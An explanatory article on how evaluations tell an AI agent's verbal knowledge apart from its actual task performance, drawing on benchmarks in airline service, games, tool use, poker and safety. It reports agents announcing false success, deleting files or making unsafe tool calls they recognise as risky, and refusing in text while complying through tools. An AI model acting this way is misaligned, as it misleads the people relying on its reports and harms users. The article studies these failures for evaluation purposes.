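# How evaluations distinguish an AI agent's verbal competence from demonstrated task performance

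## The difference between describing a task and completing it

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools over many steps, such as running commands, opening web pages, placing orders or making moves in a game. Developers and researchers run tests called evaluations before anyone relies on an agent. They usually evaluated early language models by grading their answers to questions. Agents are harder to evaluate because they also change things outside the conversation, and what an agent says about a task may not match what it did. For example, an agent can explain a refund policy perfectly and tell the customer that the money is on its way without ever issuing the refund.

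The model in an AI agent acts through a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness assembles each prompt, passes the model's output to the right tool, returns the result to the model and starts the next round.

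The transcript is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and tool result. The end state is the condition of the database, files, game or account when the agent stops. An outcome check is a test, usually a program, that measures success by the end state and not by what the agent says. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

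### Six things a test can observe

A tester can check an agent's work at several points between asking about a task and seeing it finished. For example, a fictional customer wants to cancel a flight and get her money back. She bought an economy ticket by credit card at 5 p.m. yesterday, without insurance, and it is now 3 p.m. Under the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the agent may cancel if she has not yet flown any part of the trip and one of four conditions holds: she booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or her insurance covers the reason. The refund goes to the original payment method. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) still gives agents a similar policy.

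| What a test can observe | Where the evidence is | A correct run |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge when asked | The answer to a direct question, outside any task | Economy tickets qualify within 24 hours of booking |
| Belief about the present situation | Answers to questions during the run, or the rationale (the reasoning that the agent writes down before or with an action) | This booking is 22 hours old and she has not flown |
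| Stated decision | The message that announces a choice | The agent will cancel and refund |
| Action | The tool call in the transcript | A call to cancel the right reservation, after the customer's explicit yes |
| End state | The database after the run | No active booking, and a refund to her credit card |
| Final report | The last message to the customer | The booking is gone and the money will arrive in 5 to 7 business days |

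An agent can fail at any step between knowing a rule and applying it. Suppose it states the 24-hour condition correctly when asked about the rules. It may then see the word "yesterday" in the customer's message and assume the booking is too old without opening the record. Or it may open the record, work out that the booking is 22 hours old, and still tell the customer that economy tickets are non-refundable.

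Even if the agent correctly decides to cancel the customer's reservation and refund her, it can fail to do so. The policy forbids it to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, so it may promise to cancel and then stop. It may also make the call with the number of her other reservation. Even a correct call leaves the wrong end state if the payment system times out, or if the refund needs a second call and the run reaches its step limit first. The agent's final message can also be wrong. For example, it may promise the money within 5 to 7 business days when the booking is gone and the database shows no refund. A claim of completion that the end state contradicts is called a false success.

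An agent can also reach the right result after making a mistake earlier in the chain. The cancellation tool in this policy does not check the rules, so the agent has to. An agent that cancels for anyone who asks will therefore handle this customer correctly, and it would get full marks on a test made up only of eligible customers. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) describe a version of this problem in *τ-bench*, the predecessor of the newer suite. Their score multiplies two values, each 0 or 1: whether the final database matches a goal state that the agent cannot see, and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. They note that a full score may be necessary for success but not sufficient, since an agent might have acted without the customer's confirmation. Checking for that confirmation requires reading the transcript.

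Belief is the hardest of the six to observe. A model's rationale is just more text, and the model may have chosen its action in some other way. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a more direct method called linear probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a fact from the model's internal activations. But a model can encode a fact without using it, and this kind of internal evidence is mostly unavailable for agents carrying out tasks.

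### Knowing how and knowing that

Gilbert Ryle drew a form of this distinction long before AI agents existed. In a 1946 paper and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he separated knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts an argument that Ryle adapted from Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher states the missing rule as another premise, and the student accepts it but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Adding more statements does not help, because knowing a rule is, in Ryle's words, "realized in performances which conform to the rule".

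Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true, and many of them add that the person must grasp the fact in a practical way. The dispute is still open, but a tester doesn't need to settle it. If an instructor points at a swimmer and tells a student "that is a way in which you could swim too", the student has learned a truth but may still be unable to swim. Intellectualists accept this and try to explain it.

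### Why exams say more about people than about models

Schools and licensing boards ask people to explain things and infer that they can do them, and some evidence supports this inference. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked the licensing-exam scores of 1,744 physicians in Pennsylvania to the records of 150,907 hospital patients. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital, after adjustment for the patients' age, illness and other differences. The association is modest, with a confidence interval from 1% to 11%, and the study came from within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has a stake in the exam.

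*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few good questions can test a person's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand it in few and regular ways. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake. The same inference applies to a model only if it misunderstands concepts in the ways people do.

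*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* defines an interpretation $f$ of a concept as a function that sorts every relevant example or definition into valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that humans can hold. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions such that any $f$ in $F_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on all of them must be $f^*$. A well-made exam consists of keystones, so a person who answers them all correctly understands the concept. The same is true of models if their set of possible interpretations, $F_l$, is the same as $F_h$. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no human does, it can answer every keystone correctly and still have the concept wrong.

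Mancoridis and colleagues then tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example under constraints, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They misjudged whether a given example was genuine in somewhat more than a quarter of cases, where guessing would be wrong half the time. Requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition before crediting a model with a concept made the exam only modestly more predictive.

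These models are old, so the study's design is now more useful than its results. To address the concern that people might fail the same tasks, the researchers showed that the models made mistakes no competent person would make, which is weaker evidence than a human control group would provide. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) applies a similar filter to newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A physician first checks each model's explanations of clinical scoring systems. The model then makes decisions using only the systems it explained correctly, so its errors can't be due to not knowing the rules.

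Exams also differ from work in how much information they supply. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) points out that a licensing question contains everything needed to answer it, while a clinician has to gather the information step by step. The exam therefore provides the second item in the table, the facts of the present situation, which the agent in the airline case had to look up. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that a near-perfect licensing score does not certify how a model will handle a patient who tells only part of the story. However, the article also reports that an OpenAI model outperformed attending physicians at every diagnostic point measured in a blinded comparison on real emergency cases. High scores can accompany real diagnostic skill, but they don't show whether the model would have collected the facts itself.

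Medical schools do not rely on written exams alone to assess students. Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019), in *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education*, describe George Miller's 1990 scheme, which puts knowledge at the bottom, then applied knowledge, skill in simulated consultations, and performance with real patients at the top. They worry about the upper levels because a student can ask the right questions and name the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning. They cite a study of 65 fourth-year students whose scores in observed, simulated consultations did not correlate with their diagnostic reasoning. The study is small, but it is a reason to keep an agent's transcript even when the agent passes the outcome check.

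### What a failed run leaves open

Evaluators need to interpret a failed run as carefully as a fluent explanation, because an agent may fail a task it is capable of doing. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand how the question is worded. Similarly, the airline agent may fail because its harness offers no refund tool, loses the policy when it trims old messages, or stops the run after too few steps. An outcome check records the same failure in each case.

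The resulting error can be large. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. One of the company's researchers then found that the grading program rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. After Anthropic fixed the test and switched to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic had an interest in the higher score, and because it made both changes together, the two scores do not show how much each contributed. Either way, 42% was a poor measure of what the model could do. The same model also "failed" one of Barres and colleagues' flight-booking tasks by finding a policy loophole that served the customer better than the expected answer.

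A model that can state a fact but fails to apply it sometimes does better when the prompt includes a one-sentence reminder. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave small open models short stories and asked what a character was aware of, then what the character would do. Llama-3.1-8B answered the first kind of question correctly 99.4% of the time and the second kind 28.9% of the time, worse than guessing between two options. Researchers call this kind of shortfall between what a model can state and what it does a knowing-doing gap. A reminder about the character's mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%, so much of the failure was recoverable. Saxena and colleagues add that even errors that remain after every remedy they tried would not prove that a model lacks the ability.

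That is a fair point about the model, but customers use the agent as it is supplied. If nobody has written the reminder into the harness, they get the performance that the low figure describes. A test result applies to a particular model with a particular harness, set of tools and budget, so a failure shows only that this combination did not do the task under those conditions. To conclude that the model cannot do the task, a tester has to vary the harness, tools and budget and find that it still fails. Even then, the conclusion covers only the variations tested.

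### Opponents, scarcity and deadlines

In the airline case, time doesn't advance while the agent works. The policy states the time once, in text, so the customer's 24-hour window, which has two hours left, never closes. If the clock were running and the window closed at 5:00, the right decision at 4:55 would be wrong at 5:05, and a careful analysis that took fifteen minutes could be entirely correct but too late to be useful.

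The right action also depends on events when resources are scarce. If the customer asks for the last seat on another flight, giving it to her means refusing the next caller who wants it, and whether that is wise depends on calls that have not come in yet. An agent that runs a shop can state a sound rule for reordering stock and still go broke, because each purchase changes what it can afford afterwards.

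A task is also harder when an opponent can respond to the agent's moves. For example, taking callers' word for the date of a booking works while callers are honest, but once they learn that the agent does this, some will falsely say they booked yesterday.

A prepared explanation can only describe what to do if stock is low, the caller is lying, or time is short. During the run, the agent still has to notice which of these conditions applies and act before it changes. Even a cooperative second party makes this harder. Barres and colleagues compared agents that controlled every tool themselves with agents that had to guide a simulated customer, who was trying to cooperate, through some of the steps on the customer's own phone. Success was around 20% lower when the customer had to carry out steps, in tests of 2025 models including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

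## Tests that ask a model a question and then make it act

An agent may act wrongly because it lacks a fact or because it fails to use a fact it has. Testers try to separate these causes with paired tests, which examine the same model on the same point twice. The tester first asks the model a question, such as whether an economy ticket booked 22 hours ago qualifies for a refund, and then puts it in a conversation with a customer who holds that ticket.

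To measure a knowing-doing gap, a tester has to count the bad actions on points the model answered correctly. The average scores for answers and actions are not enough to determine that count. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and acts correctly on 60 of the same points. Its 40 bad actions might include all 30 points it got wrong when asked, leaving only 10 that it knew and failed to apply. Or all 40 might be on points it had answered correctly.

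### Fatal moves and untried buttons

An early example is *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024), which had language models play NetHack, a dungeon exploration game that takes people years to master, and five easier games. At each step, the model received a description of its surroundings and replied with an action. In NetHack, the models often left the dungeon shortly after the start, which ends the game at once. Yet when the researchers asked them in a separate conversation what happens to a player who leaves from the first level, they correctly answered that the player dies instantly. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it called rotten food very dangerous when asked. Models also died from overeating after the prompt had advised them against it.

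Among the 2024 models tested, OpenAI's o1-preview made the most progress in NetHack, at 1.57%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average across the six games, at 32.64%. The NetHack score depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the agent reaches, according to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page. BALROG's public leaderboard covers newer models, but it scores only their progress in the games. A higher score would show that a model gets further, but not whether it still makes moves that it can identify as fatal. Testing that would require repeating the questions as well as the games.

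The questions were also easier than the game for reasons that have little to do with acting. They named the danger, which the player had to notice for itself. During play, Paglieri and colleagues asked the models for the next action without prompting them to reason first, and showed them only their last 16 observations. The short history matters for the rotten food because a corpse in NetHack becomes dangerous with age, and an agent with no record of when the monster died may not realise that the corpse is old. Leaving the dungeon is a clearer case of the gap between what a model says and what it does, since the agent needs no memory to see that it is on the first level.

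*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these problems by having the model write out what it knows immediately before it acts. The paper uses a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in decision theory. The player faces several buttons, each giving a random reward around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. The player has 50 presses to divide between learning about the buttons and pressing the one that looks best.

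A well-known solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, which gives every button a value and presses the button with the highest one:

$$\text{UCB}_i = \bar{r}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the average reward from button $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the player presses the button more often, and it is infinite for a button never pressed. Schmied and colleagues used UCB as a reference policy and scored the model's choices against it.

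For example, suppose there are three buttons and the player has made six presses.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value | Class of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 | Other |
| Blue | 2 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 1.84 | Greedy |
| Green | 0 | None yet | Infinite | Infinite | Optimal |

The rule presses green. If green gives 0.2, its value becomes 2.17, which is still the highest, so the rule presses it again. If green then gives nothing, its value falls to 1.54 while blue's has risen to 1.94, and the rule switches to blue.

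The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, 64 bandit problems of 50 presses each. They told it to write down the UCB rule, calculate the value of every button and act on the result. To score knowing, they checked whether the button with the highest value in the model's calculations also had the highest true value. They didn't require exact arithmetic, because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots. To score doing, they called a choice optimal if it had the highest true value, greedy if it had the highest value only among the buttons already tried, and other if it was neither.

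The model's working was correct 87% of the time. In those cases, according to the paper's results section, it made the greedy choice, pressing a button it had already tried, 58% of the time and the optimal choice 21% of the time. The introduction puts the greedy share at 64%, and the appendix puts correct working at 89%. On any of these figures, the model usually worked out the right answer but then made the greedy choice more often than not.

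Under this scoring, a choice can be greedy only while some button remains untried, because once the player has tried them all, the best of the tried buttons is the best button. The result therefore describes a specific failure to explore, which is leaving buttons untried. In one answer printed in the paper, after 11 presses of two buttons, the model wrote that the others had infinite value and added "We'll explore these later". It then said that green, which it had already pressed seven times, had the highest value, and pressed green. Its action matched its stated decision, so the mistake came between the calculation and the decision, not between the decision and the action. Some later game tests measure this distinction directly.

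Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that lead to higher rewards more likely. The models wrote their reasoning, pressed a button and learned from the payout. Both ended with lower regret, which is the reward a player loses compared with always pressing the best button. In problems with ten buttons, the share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried at least once rose by about 12 percentage points. Adding a training bonus for pressing untried buttons raised that share from 50% to 70%.

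The researchers describe this as narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not train this way. A model could learn to try more buttons without getting any better at using its own calculations. They also found a simpler remedy, which was to have the untrained 27-billion-parameter model try every button once at the start. It then performed almost as well as UCB, so it could use the information but had not gathered it on its own. All three models are small by today's standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

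### Different ways of finding out what a model knows

Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples of concepts the models had defined correctly. Failure rates ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, produced words that did not fit it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

The researchers built two further tests to measure this kind of contradiction. In one, a model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. The models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases on average, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases and OpenAI's o3-mini in fewer than 2%. In the other test, a model wrote new questions related to an exam question it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its own answers. The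 models' grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time on average, and o3-mini did no better, at 33%. A model can therefore be consistent in one pair of tasks and inconsistent in another. A contradiction doesn't show whether the model went wrong when it answered or when it graded.

Establishing what a model knows about its own abilities is harder than grading a definition. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied whether four small open models used a calculator or a search tool when they needed one. They first had each model attempt every problem ten times without tools. If it failed even once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that problem. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it.

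The models' tool use did not match their needs in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. These figures include both failing to call a needed tool and calling an unnecessary one. Llama-3.2-3B failed to call a calculator it needed in 39% of all arithmetic problems, while most of Qwen3-8B's mismatches were unnecessary calls. The mismatch rate is not an error rate, because an unnecessary call wastes time but need not produce a wrong answer, and a model that is right nine times out of ten may reasonably answer without help.

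Cheng and colleagues used linear probing to find out whether the models recognised when they needed a tool. In the two models they traced problem by problem, most mismatches were cases where the probe gave the right answer but the model acted against it. They conclude that the models often recognised the need for a tool but failed to call one.

This is weaker evidence than a model's own statement that it needs a tool. The researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, so it may have picked up features that make a problem hard, such as the length of a sum, without the model treating them as a reason to get help. They acknowledge that their evidence of recognition is only correlational. Still, when they used the probe to force or block tool calls, Qwen3-8B's mismatches on held-out arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

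When asked directly whether they needed a tool, the models gave yes-or-no answers that had little relation to their real needs. On arithmetic, though, they acted against their own answers in only 2% to 20% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B said it did not need a tool for any of the factual questions, and it never searched. These answers suggest that the models mostly lacked self-knowledge, while the probe suggests that they mostly had it and failed to act on it. The size of a knowing-doing gap therefore depends heavily on how the tester measures knowing.

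### Dangerous commands and refused requests

Paired tests matter most for safety when the action is harmful and hard to undo, such as running a command that deletes every file on a computer. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with 328 transcripts in which agents took risky actions in a simulated environment. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered.

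Tang and colleagues turned each transcript into three tests. First, they gave the model a short summary of what the agent had done and asked whether it was risky. Then they showed it the full transcript and asked the same question. Finally, they cut the transcript off just before the risky action and had the model carry on as the agent. Across nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the pass rate was above 98% for the summaries, between 60% and 88% for the full transcripts, and between 5% and 26% when the model had to act.

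The design exaggerates the difference. The right answer to every question was "yes," so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The researchers also chose scenarios in which agents had already behaved badly, so other agents were likely to do poorly in them too. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's performance, scored the actions, and the researchers counted an action as safe only if it received the highest score. The study shows that models will often take actions they can identify as risky, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so in ordinary work.

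*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared models' refusals in chat with the tool calls they made. It used matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a version for plain chat and versions for a model with tools that could, for example, start a wire transfer or change a student's grade. Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe calls, such as those that requested protected patient data or left a required approval blank. The study followed a design by Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), but counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat, so that the model's general willingness to refuse would not affect the result.

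The five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. In the ordinary version with tools, they made an unsafe call on between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they had refused in chat. Command R's low rate isn't evidence of caution, since it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The rules wrongly flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs.

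A model can even refuse and comply in the same message. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) examined seven models with a retrieval tool, which fetches information for the model to use. It reports that 33.6% of the tool calls made for harmful requests came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. Anyone who read only the text would have recorded those cases as refusals.

### How much of the gap comes from the prompt

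The main objection to these tests is that the question and the task differ in more than whether the model has to act. A question is usually short and states the issue directly, while a task may present it within a long record full of tool descriptions. Language models are sensitive to such differences, so a gap between a model's answers and its actions might show only that it responds differently to different prompts. In Gupta and colleagues' test, for example, the chat prompts did not mention tools and the other prompts named specific ones, so the wording changed along with the opportunity to act.

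There is good evidence that prompts account for part of the difference between what models say and what they do. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) moved eight models from ordinary chat to tool use in stages, and all eight refused less often by the end. In one stage, the models could see the tools but were told to answer in ordinary English, so they did not yet have to act. This stage accounted for between 35% and 88% of the total fall in refusals. The range was 23% to 62% when the researchers also removed a prompt instruction about making tool calls.

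Safety instructions and reviews before each action also reduce the gap by prompting models to use what they know about risk. In Gupta and colleagues' test, Gemma 3 27B made unsafe calls on 25% of the requests it refused when its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) was neutral, and on 3% when the prompt included safety reminders. The rate fell from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B and barely changed for Mistral 7B. In Tang and colleagues' test, safety instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 18% to 55%, and the rate reached 80% when a second copy of the model also reviewed each proposed action before the agent could carry it out.

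However, length and format don't explain the whole gap between recognising a risk and acting safely. Tang and colleagues' second test used full transcripts, which were about as long and detailed as the task itself. On average, the models recognised the risk in 78% of these transcripts, compared with more than 98% of the short summaries. The longer, more detailed prompt may well explain that drop. But the models acted safely in only 13% of cases, and prompt length can't explain this much larger drop. It may come partly from the bias toward "yes" and partly from the difference between judging an action that someone has already taken and choosing one.

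A mismatch between a model's stated answer and its action is harder to attribute to the prompt when both occur in a single response, because the prompt was the same for both. Gemma 2 27B calculated the values of the buttons and chose the wrong one in the same response. The refusals in *Before Retrieval Begins* are less clear evidence, because the model wrote them after issuing the call, so they could not have prevented it. The model seems more likely to have recognised the problem too late than to have recognised it and gone ahead anyway.

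Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models, using a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal. They found that this pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and that weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the pattern to its level in the matching chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the models stopped calling tools rather than making safer calls. The presence of tools seems to weaken whatever produces refusals, but this only partly explains the unsafe calls.

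If a tester asks the question and sets the task in the same conversation, the question can change the action. When Cheng and colleagues asked models whether they needed a tool before letting them solve the problem, Qwen3-8B changed whether it called the calculator in 49% of arithmetic problems. Separate conversations avoid this, but then the prompts differ. A better approach is to copy the conversation just before the agent decides, ask the question in one copy and let the agent continue in the other. The agent then acts without having seen the question, and both copies share the same history.

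Whatever causes the gap, a refusal rate measured in plain chat will overstate how often agents refuse in practice, because agents work with tools and long histories in their context.

### Telling ignorance from inability

Even in a careful pair of tests, the questions can omit a fact that the task requires. Testers can also control what the agent knows by giving it the same task twice, once with the necessary information and once without it. If the agent succeeds only with the information, then lack of knowledge was the obstacle, but if it fails even with the information, the failure has another cause.

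Such a test works only if the agent cannot already know the answer, so Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, wrote tasks around invented company rules. For instance, a calculation might use a baseline of 235 where an outsider would assume 240. A short file contained the rules, reference tables and useful code. The instructions were the same with or without the file. They referred only to the in-house specification, and an agent that had none was to follow common practice. An agent without the file would therefore still give a definite answer that a program could check.

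The researchers ran 15 tasks five times each with Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The agent passed 68% of the runs with the file and none without it. When they gave it a plausible file with the wrong rules on one task, it failed all five runs. This suggests that the file's content mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

The zero is mostly a result of the design, because no amount of skill would tell an agent that a company divides by 235. The 32% of runs that failed with the file are more informative, because the agent had access to the rules and still did not produce the right result. Tian and colleagues do not claim to separate knowledge from other abilities, such as finding the file and using tools. Some files also contained code for difficult algorithms, which a sufficiently skilled agent could have written itself. A second agent, Qwen3.6-Plus in a different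 harness, passed only 22.7% of its runs with the same files. Because both the model and the harness changed, the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

In ordinary work, an agent often has to ask someone for information. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests agents that must question a simulated user while they complete tasks in various apps. An agent running GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of the tasks when the user refused to tell it anything. When the researchers put all of the user's information in the prompt, the agent still completed less than the 85.3% it had completed on the original AppWorld tasks, which don't require questioning a user. The researchers take this as a sign that agents have trouble using the information, but some of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of tasks.

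*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) counts failures to obtain information separately from failures to carry out the work. The researchers divided the knowledge and permissions needed for existing tasks among simulated people, whom the agent had to approach. Across the range of models, cases of missing information fell from 37 to 10, while failures in carrying out the task stayed nearly flat. The analysis was exploratory and couldn't distinguish cases where the agent failed to ask from cases where the simulated person failed to answer. Still, the results suggest that agents can get much better at obtaining the information they need without getting much better at using it.

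Missing knowledge explains even less of agents' failures in *GoldiBench* (2026), which tests agents in professional editing software. At one level, the agent receives a starting version, a target version and the right tools, and only has to work out how strongly to apply each tool. Giving agents the application's manual changed no model's pass rate. Reference cards, example images and measurements of what each setting does helped only GPT-6.1, whose pass rate rose from 17% to 24% or 25%. The same help moved the open models' results further from the target.

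## Games in which the best move can be calculated

When an agent has the facts it needs but still fails, the tester needs a right answer to compare with each step between the facts and the action to find where it went wrong. Some games, such as poker, provide one. Poker has some of the uncertainty of a negotiation or a market, because players can't see each other's cards and opponents respond to every bet. But everyone knows the deck and the rules, so a program can calculate a good move from the same information the agent has.

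The most demanding reference policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins exactly what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average against any opponent, provided the players take turns going first. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player Texas Hold'em against the researchers' company's poker program, which comes close to an equilibrium. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) per 100 hands. GPT-4 lost 136.2, more than twice what a player loses by folding at every opportunity. The newest models tested date from March 2026, and losses had been shrinking quickly, so later models may well do better.

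A loss rate shows that an agent plays badly, but not why. When Provost and colleagues read GPT-5.3's reasoning, they found that it misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. It usually misread them when it first received them, and the error persisted for the rest of the hand.

Playing against a near-perfect opponent doesn't reveal every weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, although anyone who noticed the habit would win every round. The poker program doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it doesn't exploit predictable play either. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably easy to exploit, because their play varies much less than an equilibrium strategy does.

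### Checking a poker decision by hand

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used a simpler reference policy to find where mistakes arise. It compares two quantities. A hand's equity is the share of the pot it would win on average if the betting stopped and the dealer turned over the remaining cards. A program can estimate this by dealing those cards at random many times, 500 in this study. The pot odds are the cost of staying in the hand, as a share of the pot after the player has paid it. If the pot holds $P$ chips and it costs $C$ to call (match the current bet), a player with equity $E$ who calls can expect to gain

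$$E(P + C) - C$$

chips, assuming nobody bets again. This is positive when $E$ is greater than $C/(P+C)$, which is the pot odds. For example, calling 10 chips into a pot of 50 gives pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. A player with equity of 0.42 would gain 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips on average by calling and nothing by folding.

Wang's prompt gave the agent a rule based on these numbers: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one logged hand, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise because the estimated equity was above the raising threshold of 0.217. The agent instead announced a call, explaining that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents".

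The agent had the numbers and the rule, but instead of deciding to raise, it made a decision that its reasoning didn't support. Wang's study measures how often this happens, and separately how often an agent announces one decision and carries out another.

### A gap created by the way decisions were read

Wang ran 200 hands with each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Copies of the same model filled all four seats, and each copy had different instructions. One copy had to reason step by step, write its decision on a line beginning with a fixed tag, and then give its action in a format the simulator could execute.

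Wang extracted the announced decision with two programs, which gave very different results. One read the tag, and the other searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match.

| Model | Action contradicts decision inferred from free text | Action contradicts tagged decision | Responses with a readable tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% | 95% |
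| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Not measurable | 1.4% | 62% |

The phrase search often went wrong because a player reasoning about a hand mentions several moves before choosing one. If the agent considers calling but decides to raise, the search may record a call as its decision, and the raise then appears to contradict it. The search also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning separately from its answer, so there was almost nothing to search.

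Wang chose the phrase search as an example of a naive method and doesn't claim that published studies made the same mistake. But the result affects how to read earlier evidence of a knowing-doing gap in poker. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the small model Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold a weak hand and then raised. The researchers had an LLM judge score 20 rationales from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. The scores for consistency between reasoning and action ranged from 1.53 to 1.88, which they took as evidence of a gap because professional-style play scored 2. But every model scored higher on consistency than on the other two measures, which were getting the facts of the hand right and reasoning from principles instead of rules of thumb.

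However, the rates below 2% come from an unusually easy case, in which the agent wrote a one-word decision and almost immediately repeated it as its action. Cancelling an airline booking takes more steps, so an agent has more chances to depart from its decision, and the poker result doesn't show how often it would. The figure for DeepSeek-Reasoner also leaves out the 38% of responses that had no readable tag.

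### Where the poker decisions went wrong

To examine the reasoning itself, Wang had Haiku play another 150 hands and write its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate lines. A program could read all four in 1,928 decisions. Haiku's choice matched the reference policy in 62.1% of these decisions. Of the 731 errors, 653 were complete enough to classify.

In 37.8% of those errors, Haiku's estimate of its equity was more than 0.15 away from the simulated value. Another 28.8% were close calls near a threshold. In the remaining 33.4% (218 decisions), Haiku had reasonable inputs and the correct rule but gave a decision that didn't follow from them. Wang calls these rule misapplications. They were common, at 11.3% of all the decisions the program could read, but were not the main cause of error.

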